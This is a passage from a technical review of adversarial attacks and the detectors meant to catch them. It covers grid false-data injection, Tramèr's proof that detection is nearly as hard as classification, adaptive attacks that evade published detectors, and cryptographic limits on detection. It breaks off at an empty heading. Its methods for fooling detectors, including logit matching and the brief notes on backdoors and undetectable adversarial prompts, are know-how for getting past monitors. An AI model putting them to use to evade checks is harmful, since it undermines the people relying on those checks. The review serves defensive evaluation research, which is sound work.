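The two Hc terms cancel, so the residuals are the same as before, and no threshold on them can distinguish the altered outputs from the originals. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) writes the residuals as Sz, where S is a matrix with SH = 0, so multiplying by S removes anything of the form Hc.

With the three sensors, x is a single number and H is a column of three ones. An error of the form Hc adds the same amount to every reading:

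| Change | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Overall size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 |
| Add 2 to one | 12.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.67 | 1.33, −0.57, −0.77 | 1.64 |
| Add 2 to two | 12.0, 12.1, 9.9 | 11.33 | 0.67, 0.77, −1.43 | 1.76 |
| Add 2 to all three | 12.0, 12.1, 11.9 | 12.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 |

If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.30 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. The test then detects the change to one or two sensors but not the change to all three. When two readings are false, the unaltered reading has the largest residual, so an operator who responds to the alarm by discarding the most unusual reading would keep the two false ones.

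An attacker who controls only one sensor can still make small undetected changes. Adding up to 0.33 to the first reading keeps the residuals below the threshold and moves the estimate by up to 0.11. The threshold limits this kind of damage, as it does for the driving errors described earlier, but it doesn't limit errors of the form Hc.

Liu, Ning and Reiter also showed that, with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always introduce some undetected error. For the three sensors, that is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, and the attacker does need all of them. But an attacker who can choose which meters to control may need far fewer. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, four were enough to introduce some undetected error. Introducing a chosen error into one particular quantity took ten in most cases.

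The attacker needs to alter so few meters because each quantity affects only a few readings. If the attacker falsifies all of those readings consistently, no other reading contradicts them, even though more than 99% of the grid's meters are untampered.

The attacker must know H and be able to change the readings before the operator uses them. The 2009 attacks also assumed a simplified, linear model of the grid. According to *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), attacks designed for that model generally leave traces under the more accurate nonlinear one, in which the readings are h(x) plus error. But an attacker who knows the nonlinear model can choose another possible state xₐ and add h(xₐ) − h(x) to the readings, which again leaves the residuals unchanged. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng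 (2026) generated attacks of this kind on several simulated grids and concluded that operators need other defences besides consistency checks.

### Independent outputs and trusted references

In the three-sensor example, one honest sensor is enough to reveal a large error, but it takes two for the median to be approximately right. Those sensors must measure the quantity that the attacker changed. As the grid shows, honest outputs elsewhere don't help, even if there are many of them.

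The honest outputs also have to be independent. Five parties that run copies of one model give the server the same answer five times. An altered image that causes the model to make a mistake changes all five answers, much like adding 2 to all three sensor readings, even though every party is honest. Using different models gives better but incomplete protection, because adversarial examples often transfer between them.

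A trusted reference can replace the honest majority. If the operator knows that nobody can tamper with the third sensor, its reading of 9.9 shows that the other two are wrong and gives nearly the right value. Normal operating conditions can also serve as a reference. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* describes a test that compares the estimated state with these conditions, so it may catch a false state that is consistent but unusual. An attacker who picks an ordinary false state could still pass the test, for the same reason that logit matching works.

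In federated inference, the server can test the parties on images with known labels. This catches faulty models, but a dishonest party that recognises the tests can answer them correctly and send false answers to other queries. The server can also run its own model on every query to get one output that the parties cannot alter. However, that model may be less accurate than theirs, and an altered image can cause it to make errors too.

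## Does theory set a limit on detection?

The attacks described so far each defeated particular detectors, so a better detector might still be possible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) compares detection with a better-understood problem, classifying altered images correctly. If computing time doesn't matter, anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. Robust classifiers have improved slowly, so a detector that implies a far better classifier than existing ones deserves suspicion.

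### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let d(x, x′) be the distance between images x and x′. A classifier is robust for an image x at distance ε if it gives x's correct label, y, to every image within ε of x.

A "detector" here means the whole system, which either returns a label or rejects the image. It is robust for x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x itself and labels it y.
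- It either rejects or labels as y every other image within ε of x.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. In both cases, robust accuracy is the share of normal images for which the system is robust.

Tramèr builds the classifier from the detector as follows. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
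2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for any that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust for x at distance ε, and that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The original x is then within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it, so the classifier always has at least one accepted image to use. It may use a different one, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from the original:

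d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, the detector gives every image it accepts the label y. The classifier therefore returns y whatever the attacker does.

This holds for every image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε. The classifier is also at least as accurate on normal images, because it copies every label the detector gives them.

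Suppose a detector has a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. One colour value in the photograph of the truck is 100, and an attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises it to 104. If the detector rejects the altered photograph, the classifier searches photographs in which this value is between 100 and 108 and the other values are in similar ranges. All of these photographs are within eight steps of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The distance halves because, if the attacker could raise the value to 108, the search might reach 112, where the detector's robustness no longer applies.

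The resulting classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. A claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255 is therefore as doubtful as a claim of 90% for a classifier at 4/255.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender sends every bit three times, the only valid triples are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a triple, because two flips cannot turn one valid triple into the other. But choosing the nearest valid triple corrects only one flip.

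### What the construction preserves and what it costs

The classifier uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no more training images, so the construction preserves sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given error rate. Limits on what any classifier can learn from a given amount of data therefore also apply to detectors, at twice the distance. For example, earlier researchers had proved that on some tasks a classifier must give up robustness to be accurate on normal inputs, and detectors for those tasks face the same kind of trade-off.

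This classifier is too slow to use in practice. If each of the 3,072 colour values can change by up to 4/255, each can take up to nine values, so the search may cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient search would be much faster, but it could miss the accepted images, and the proof depends on finding one. Other proofs show that robust classifiers for certain artificial tasks take too long to learn. Because the search is so slow, those proofs do not extend to detectors.

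A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can also be turned into a detector, which accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepted an altered image x̂, at most ε from x, with a wrong label. The image halfway between x and x̂ would then have the same wrong label, because it is within ε/2 of x̂. But it is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this cannot happen.

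This detector is also too slow to compute exactly, and it rejects normal images near a decision boundary. For example, a classifier might have 94% accuracy on normal images and 74% robust accuracy at 8/255. The resulting detector has at least 74% robust accuracy at 16/255, but it may accept and correctly label only 74% of normal images.

### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Papers on detectors seldom report robust accuracy as defined here, so he often had to estimate it from other figures:

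robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate − classifier's error rate

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, and subtracting all three from 100% gives an implied figure of at least 56%. The implied figure may be higher because this subtraction can count an image twice, for example if the system both mislabels and rejects it.

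The result depends heavily on which attacks the researchers tried. For the log-odds test on the wide ResNet, the result is 95% using the figures for ordinary PGD and 63% using those for the defence-aware attack. Tramèr credited the test with at least 66%.

He compared 14 detectors with robust classifiers at half the distance. For 12 of them, the claimed robust accuracy was higher than the classifier's. The table shows the seven detectors that earlier sections have discussed:

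| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | 98% | 94% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | 8.9 (L2) | 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 66% | 79% |
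| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 (L∞) | 80% | 44% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 (L∞) | 7% | 5% |

The gap was at least 11 percentage points for nine of the 12 detectors and two to seven points for the other three. Tramèr chose detectors whose papers gave enough information for the comparison, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate of the proportion among detectors in general.

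Tramèr attributes most of the gaps to researchers testing their detectors against a few fixed attacks and assuming that the results applied to all attacks. None of the papers mentioned that its results implied a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr compares this omission to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs for mathematical claims, in which an approach seems to prove something much stronger that its authors never discuss.

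A detector can pass this check and still fail against an attack. The log-odds test was one of the two detectors that did not exceed the best classifier, but logit matching reduced its detection rate to 0%.

### Do better classifiers change the verdict?

Classifiers have improved since the audit. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks robust classifiers, and the best CIFAR-10 network it lists has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 models from the same benchmark, gives a slightly higher best figure, 75.28%, for a different network. That figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *RobustBench* lists that network at 73.10%, probably because a stronger attack has since lowered its score.

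These figures are for different distances from Tramèr's, but we can still use them to settle some of the comparisons. Every change allowed at a smaller distance is also allowed at a larger one, so a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the distance grows. If no classifier exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, none exceeds it at 10/255 either.

The audit also covered detectors by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), Ma and Liu (2019), and Yin and colleagues (2020). Even with the higher figures from Bunzel, five detectors still imply a classifier better than any on the benchmark:

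| Detector | Classifier that it implies | Limit for current classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 81% on CIFAR-10 at 10/255 | 75.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 80% on CIFAR-10 at 13/255 | 75.3% |
| Yin and colleagues | 90% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 0.85 | 87.3% |
| Ma and Liu | 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 95.7% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 76% on ImageNet at 5/255 | 62.1% |

The limit for Ma and Liu is the highest accuracy any of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers reaches on unaltered images. Their ImageNet claim, which implies 68% accuracy at 1/255, now looks less surprising. The best current classifier scores 78.8% on unaltered photographs and 62.1% at 4/255, so it may well exceed 68% at 1/255.

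The MNIST claim of Raghuram and colleagues cannot hold, however much classification improves. As Tramèr points out, their attack budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker can therefore usually submit a genuine image of the other digit.

The audit's conclusion therefore still holds for at least six of the 12 detectors. The benchmark figures do not show whether it holds for the other six, but attacks have defeated at least three of them, those of Grosse et al., Feinman et al. and Yu et al. The comparison may omit some newer classifiers, since the newest model Bunzel found on the benchmark dates from 2024.

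### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust detection. A detector with a surprisingly high score may be a real breakthrough. If so, it is also a breakthrough in classification, at least given unlimited computing time. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers can presumably exist.

A fast detector could also exist even if nobody can build an equally robust classifier that is fast. A good detector implies that an excellent classifier exists, but one too slow to use. If unlimited computing time makes robust classification much easier, such a classifier is not very surprising, and a strong detection claim should seem less suspicious.

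Tramèr doubts that computing time helps this much. For one artificial task, earlier researchers had proved that a more robust classifier needs more data, no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is handling new images. The classifier in the theorem also does its extra computation only after training, which should help less than unlimited computation during training. But he acknowledges that the question is open.

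Later experiments suggest that more computation improves robustness, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of different sizes on up to 300 million generated images and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that matching human accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs, even with unlimited data. These experiments varied only the computation used for training, so they do not show what an exhaustive search after training could achieve.

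Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study with human participants, about 10% of the attacked images no longer matched their original labels, which could explain the limit. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with robust accuracy well above 90% at 16/255 would imply that a classifier exists that exceeds this limit.

Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed, provide a separate comparison. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and an efficient certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector therefore withstood changes twice as large with nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem suggests. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computing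 time clearly helps with certification. A defender who had it could check every image within the budget.

The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to detectors of some attacks, such as adversarial patches. A patch can change the pixels in one connected block by any amount, and researchers measure its size by the number of pixels in the block. Two 25-pixel patches in opposite corners make a change that no single 50-pixel patch can make, so the step in the proof that adds two distances fails.

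### Detection and mitigation in classification

Cryptographers have studied a version of the problem in which computing time is limited. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, describe it as an exchange in three steps. The defender trains a model f and gives it to the attacker. The attacker sends back a batch of inputs, which can be anything at all, not just slightly altered images. The defender then responds in one of two ways:

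- In defence by detection, the defender either flags the batch or lets f's answers stand.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender computes new answers and may also flag the batch.

Either defence must seldom flag normal inputs and seldom let a batch with many wrong answers through unflagged.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. A defender with a detector can return f's labels along with the detector's flag, which meets the definition of mitigation. To build a detector from a mitigation method, the defender can compare the method's labels with f's and flag the batch if many differ. This works because each input has only one correct label, so the two labels must differ whenever f is wrong and the mitigation method is right.

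Both conversions are fast, unlike Tramèr's, but they do not close the gap in his theorem. The mitigation method is allowed to flag the batch instead of answering, while Tramèr's classifier must always give a label.

A 2026 extension of Gluch and Goldwasser's work proves that every learnable classification task allows either a successful defence or a transferable attack, in which the attacker produces inputs that look normal and fool every defender that has a given amount of computing power. The result holds if the stronger side's computing power is about the square of the weaker side's, for example about a million operations against 1,000. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) had included a third possibility, a watermark hidden in the model, which the 2026 result makes unnecessary.

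The extension also constructs a task on which the attacker wins. The task uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A normal input contains a public key, a bit (0 or 1), and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can label every normal input correctly by reading the unencrypted copy.

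An attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another random bit beside it. The unencrypted bit now differs from the encrypted one half the time. A defender who can't break the encryption can't detect the attack, and can't mitigate it either because they can do no better than guess the input's label. Attaching encrypted data to the inputs of any classification task can add the same weakness.

If public-key encryption is secure, efficient detection is impossible for some classification tasks. But the proof relies on inputs that carry an encrypted label, which photographs normally don't, and it puts no limit on how much the attacker can change an input. It therefore does not show that small changes to ordinary images are undetectable.

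### Tasks with many correct answers

Comparing answers does not work for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct outputs. Two good summaries of an article, for example, may share hardly any sentences. A detector still provides a form of mitigation, because the defender can return the model's own answers with the detector's flag. But Gluch and Goldwasser prove that mitigation is sometimes possible when detection is not.

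The proof uses an artificial task whose questions have difficulty levels. A correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question, at level k + √k or higher (with √k rounded down). For example, a correct answer to a question at level 10,000 must be at level 10,100 or higher. A model needs roughly k training samples to answer questions up to level k.

The attacker starts with an easy question and keeps giving the model its own answers as new questions. Starting from level 100, the questions reach level 10,000 in fewer than 200 rounds. A model trained on about 10,000 samples will fail soon after that. The attacker needs only a few samples because the model itself produces the harder questions.

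A detector could catch this attack by checking the level, so the attacker hides the level by encrypting the final question. Half of all normal questions are encrypted too, so the detector can't distinguish the attack from a normal question, even with many more samples than the defender used for training.

Mitigation works because the defender can answer the question without knowing whether it is an attack. The question is only slightly too hard for the model, so the defender needs only a small number of fresh samples. If the model used K samples, the defender needs a number proportional to √K, which is about 100 in this example if the constant is 1. The attacker must have far fewer than K samples, since otherwise it could produce much harder questions without the model's help.

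Gluch and Goldwasser note that the defender could also collect the extra samples during training and keep them secret. The advantage comes from information that is not in the published model, whenever the defender collects it. The proof also assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools are secure, including encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data.

The 2026 extension considers limits on computing time instead of samples. It constructs a generative task on which an attacker, within the stated limits on computing power, can defeat any model that has a fixed rule for flagging inputs. A defender can withstand the attack by doing new computation for each input, using roughly the square root of the computing power used for training. It is not known whether every generative task allows either a transferable attack or a defence with a fixed rule once one side has a large enough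 advantage in computing power.

A defender can also mitigate some backdoors, hidden weaknesses that a dishonest trainer plants in a model, without detecting whether they are present. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) do this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* when the correct answers follow a linear function or a simple polynomial. If the correct function f satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), the defender can choose a random r, query the model at x + r and r instead of x, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query on its own looks random, so a trigger hidden in x is unlikely to appear in either.

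These proofs rely on tasks with a convenient mathematical structure, but a related result exists for language models. According to the 2026 extension, Ball and colleagues (2025) showed that, for specific language models, there are some adversarial prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

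## What makes evasion harder, and by how much?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted networks with ordinary training, where small changes to the pixels can change the outputs a lot. A defender can make the outputs harder to change and can train the detector against attempts to evade it. Evasion is also harder for attackers who cannot see the network's weights.

### Networks whose outputs are harder to move

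Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each training step, the defender attacks the current images with a method such as PGD, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. The weights θ solve:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The network learns to rely less on patterns that a small change can add or remove, so its logits also tend to move less under attack. This makes logit matching harder. If x_t is the normal image that the attacker wants to copy, the altered image's logits stay at least this far from their target:

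‖Z(x) − Z(x_t)‖ − ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖

Suppose a truck's logits are 10 away from a ship's. If the attacker can move the truck's logits by 14, a close match may be possible. If adversarial training limits the movement to 4, they stay at least 6 away, and a detector that accepts only outputs within 3 of a normal ship's will reject the image. The attacker's best option is then to look for a ship whose logits are closer, or a truck whose logits are already a little like a ship's.

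Engstrom and colleagues showed the effect in 2019 by removing the limit on pixel changes and altering one image until its features in a network matched those of a second image. The altered image still looked like the first when the network was ordinary, but came to look like the second when the network was adversarially trained. To copy features in an adversarially trained network, an attacker has to draw much of the other object, which a small limit on pixel changes does not allow.

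Robust training does not help every detector, however: the noise test that Malik and colleagues developed for CLIP failed on adversarially trained versions.

### Detectors that train against attacks

Yin and colleagues (2020) applied adversarial training to the detectors themselves. Each class i has its own detector hᵢ, which should give high scores to images of that class. For a training image x of class y, training raises h_y(x). For every other class, it lowers the highest score that an attack can reach:

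max hᵢ(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and i ≠ y

The defence has two versions. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier assigns the label, and that label's detector scores the image. The generative version has no separate classifier and assigns the class whose detector gives the highest score. Both reject the image if the score is too low.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to resist them. When an attacker raised a detector's score with no limit on changes to the pixels, the image came to resemble the detector's class, as in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues. But the defenders' own test was weak, and an attack that avoided the wasted effort described earlier reduced the integrated version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

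The attack on the generative version had a related flaw. It raised the highest score among the wrong classes, regardless of the correct class's score. Suppose the "truck" detector gives a photograph of a truck a score of 4 and the "ship" detector gives it 1. Raising both scores by 2 improves the attack's objective from 1 to 3, but the label is still "truck". Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the "ship" score relative to the highest score until the label changed to "ship", then kept raising it so that the defence would accept the image. They did this for each of the nine wrong classes, using 100 PGD steps per class, and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

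Some of the remaining robustness is probably real, because doubling the number of steps and restarting the search from ten random points lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. But 37% accuracy is less than a plain classifier achieves with full adversarial training. A possible reason is that the detectors' training lowers the wrong classes' scores on attacked images but never raises the correct class's score, so an attacker can still succeed by pushing the correct score down.

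The effectiveness of adversarial training also depends on the attack the defender trains against. Tramèr and colleagues found this with ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it, but doesn't try to detect attacks. An adversarially trained version was 50% accurate under an attack like the one used in its training. When the attackers averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, accuracy fell to 32%. The same type of network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it weaker.

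Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, gave the network a different lesson. They did not ask it to label attacked images correctly, but to lose confidence as the change δ grows. For a network with K classes, the training target is a mixture of the correct label and an even spread:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^ρ

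With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target probability for the correct class is 1 on the original image, about 0.41 when the perturbation uses a tenth of its budget, and about 0.10 when it uses half. The training attack searches for images on which the network assigns high confidence to a wrong class, and the network learns to give low-confidence predictions on those images. At test time, the defender rejects images with a low maximum softmax probability.

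A network that has learned to be uncertain about the largest changes within the budget may also be uncertain about changes beyond it. Stutz and colleagues found that the method rejected larger changes, and changes limited by other distance measures, better than ordinary adversarial training did. As with Yin's detectors, this evidence depends on which attacks were tried, and a stronger attack might succeed.

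### A detector with a proof

*Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) adds a "reject" class to a classifier to build a certified detector. The goal is to prove, for an image with label y, that in every perturbed version within the budget, either y or "reject" has a higher logit than every wrong class.

Nobody can check all those images one by one, so the proof works with ranges. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, then calculates the range of every value in each layer, up to the logits. For example, if a lies between 1 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, then 2a − b must lie between 1 and 4. If the lowest possible logit for "truck" or for "reject" is above the highest possible logit for every other class, the photograph of the truck is safe against any attack within the budget, including ones nobody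 has invented yet.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal, then a − b is always 0, but the calculation gives a range of −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the proof fails for many images that are safe. Training can keep the ranges narrow, but this usually lowers accuracy.

The certified detector in Tramèr's comparison and Yin's generative detectors both had 37% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255, but a better attack could still lower the figure for Yin's detectors.

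### Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs unlike the training data, such as a house number given to a network that recognises animals and vehicles. Defenders have borrowed their scores to detect attacks. One is the maximum softmax probability. Another is the energy, which uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

A high energy is suspicious. The photograph of the truck, with logits of 9, 6 and eight zeros, has an energy of about −9. If all ten logits were 1, the energy would be about −3.3. An attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and keeping the energy low, conflict little because raising the logit of the wrong class helps with both.

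*Learning to Verify* includes attacks aimed directly at the maximum softmax probability and energy scores. On CIFAR-10, the AUC under these attacks was 2.7% for maximum softmax probability and 1.9% for energy, so adversarial images almost always scored as more normal than normal images did. A simplified Mahalanobis detector did even worse, with an AUC of 0.6%.

Those attacks started from images that belonged to one of the network's classes. Kaya and colleagues instead started from images of house numbers, which belonged to none of the classes, and altered them to evade ReAct.

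### A second network that checks the first

The main proposal in *Learning to Verify*, from 2026, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a verifier, which starts as a copy of it. The verifier then trains on images that an attacker has altered to fool both networks. If f is the classifier, g the verifier, y the correct label and t the attacker's target, the training attack looks for an image x′ within 8/255 that minimises:

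L(f(x′), t) − L(g(x′), y) + 0.05 · G(x′, t)

The first term makes the classifier predict t, and the second keeps the verifier from recognizing y. G measures how far the classifier's hidden values are from the usual pattern, or "signature", for class t. The verifier learns to give the original label anyway.

In use, the verifier only needs to evaluate the label the classifier outputs. If the classifier outputs "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.3, the suspicion score is 0.7. Each label has its own threshold, which rejects about 5% of normal images.

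The researchers attacked each detector using its own score. They tested CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN and STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector then accepted:

| Detector | Limit on the change | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | L∞, 8/255 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
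| Energy | L∞, 8/255 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis | L∞, 8/255 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Verifier | L∞, 8/255 | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier | L2, 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

Against L∞ attacks, the verifier is clearly better than the older scores. Almost all of the improvement comes from training on images that target the verifier. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, attackers evaded the verifier 99.8% of the time without this training and 53.8% with it. The signatures did not improve detection, and removing them lowered the evasion rate on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%. They did help the verifier label normal images correctly.

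The verifier's weak L2 results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN may be due more to the size of the changes than to their kind. Changing every value of an image from either dataset by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes. If the STL-10 images kept their original size of 96 by 96 pixels, the same L∞ change has an L2 length of about 5.2, and the L2 limit of 3.0 is the tighter one.

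The classifier labels about 93% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifier rejects about 6% of normal images, so together they handle about 88% correctly without an attack. If the verifier catches 43% of L∞ attacks on those images, robust accuracy is roughly 38%. It might be lower against an attacker who tried all nine wrong classes, since each attack here aimed for only one. Tramèr and colleagues report more than 40% from adversarial training alone for the same type of network, a ResNet-18. The verifier's main advantage is that the original classifier keeps its accuracy on normal images, which adversarial training usually reduces.

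### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that uses values from a classifier's hidden layers stops working when the defender replaces the classifier, because those values change. *GraphRectify* attempts to keep the old detector usable. Its detector takes values from four depths of the network and condenses each set into 128 numbers, called a node. It then measures how similar the four nodes are, lets similar nodes influence one another, and calculates a suspicion score from the result.

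To use the detector with a new classifier, the defender runs the old network alongside it and nudges each new node v using the matching old node u:

corrected v = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

R is a small trained network, and tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1, so no number in the node can change by more than 0.1. The part of the detector that compares the nodes stays fixed.

*GraphRectify* tested its detector on three datasets and three changes of network, using attacks that targeted the new classifier and the detector together. Its average AUC was 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better. At a fixed threshold, *GraphRectify* correctly identified 71% of images as normal or adversarial.

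The results for individual attacks suggest that the attackers could have evaded the detector better. The detector's AUC was 83.6% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and 91.2% against an attack with 100 steps. A longer search should evade the detector at least as well, because it can include anything that a single step achieves. All four attacks weighted the classifier and the detector equally. The longer attacks may have used most of their steps to increase the classifier's error more than necessary, as happens with other weighted sums.

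### Detectors for models that combine images and text

*GeoDetect* protects networks such as CLIP by comparing a new image's embedding with those of a random batch of normal images. The paper argues that attacks push embeddings away from the region where normal ones lie, which should increase their average distance from normal embeddings.

It tests several scores based on this idea. The simplest is the average distance to the ten nearest normal embeddings. Another is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest ones, with r_max as the largest:

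LID = ( −(1/k) Σ log(rⱼ / r_max) )⁻¹

The LID detector calculates a score from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. Two neighbours at distances of 5 and 10 give a score of about 2.9, while distances of 9 and 10 give about 19. Having many neighbours at nearly the same distance is typical of a space with many dimensions, and a high score is suspicious. The detector calculates the score at several layers and combines the results.

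The adaptive attacker subtracted one-tenth of the detector's score from the main attack objective, so the search also tried to make the image look normal. This attacker knew everything except which normal images the detector would use for comparison. The table shows the AUC for attacks on image embeddings in Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with captions:

| Model | Nearest neighbours: ordinary attack | Nearest neighbours: adaptive attack | LID: ordinary attack | LID: adaptive attack |
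|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 100% | 68% | 98% | 84% |
| CLIP, transformer | 100% | 61% | 99% | 32% |
| ALBEF | 100% | 51% | 95% | 72% |
| TCL | 96% | 51% | 91% | 77% |

On these models, the nearest-neighbour score became little or no better than guessing, which corresponds to an AUC of 50%, although *GeoDetect* describes its results as robust. LID performed better, especially on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, where its AUC stayed between 84% and 95%.

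Even LID's better figures may overstate how well it resists evasion. On TCL, for one attack that targeted the combined embedding of image and text, the AUC rose from 85% to 92% when the attacker tried to evade the detector, so the attack was not working properly. The attacker also used a single fixed weight for the detector's score, and for CLIP it estimated LID from 20 neighbours while the detector used 100.

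*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for attacks on models that describe images in words. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a layer's values from a small selection of learned features. The autoencoder has 32,768 features and uses at most 64 for each part of an image. The defender compares normal and attacked images and picks the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacks. The detector flags a new image if it activates unusually many of these features.

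SAEgis generally worked well even when the test images differed from those used to choose the features. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 97.3% on familiar kinds of images and 94.4% on unfamiliar ones. These scores average the counts from three layers. When SAEgis used only one late layer, a change of attack method could reduce the share of attacks caught to 35%. With three layers, it caught 99% in the same test.

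The SAEgis paper has no adaptive test. Its attacks were designed to change how the model would describe the image, but none were designed to keep the 256 features inactive. *GeoDetect* also had near-perfect scores on CLIP before its attackers took the detector into account, so the SAEgis figures are little evidence of how well it would detect attacks by someone who knows its design.

Adaptive attackers have also weakened detectors for language models.

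### Hiding the detector

Most of these attackers could see the weights of both the classifier and the detector. Keeping the detector secret helps less than one might expect. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner computed attacks on one copy of an extra-class network, and these attacks fooled another copy 98% of the time. Hiding the classifier as well can make evasion harder. When Kaya and colleagues moved their batch attack to a different network, for example, it succeeded less often and was much easier to detect.

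An attacker without a good substitute network can learn from the real one by sending it queries. These black-box attacks change an image slightly, check whether the answer has moved in the direction the attacker wants, and repeat. They may need thousands of queries, which the defender can also use as evidence of an attack.

### Watching the history of queries

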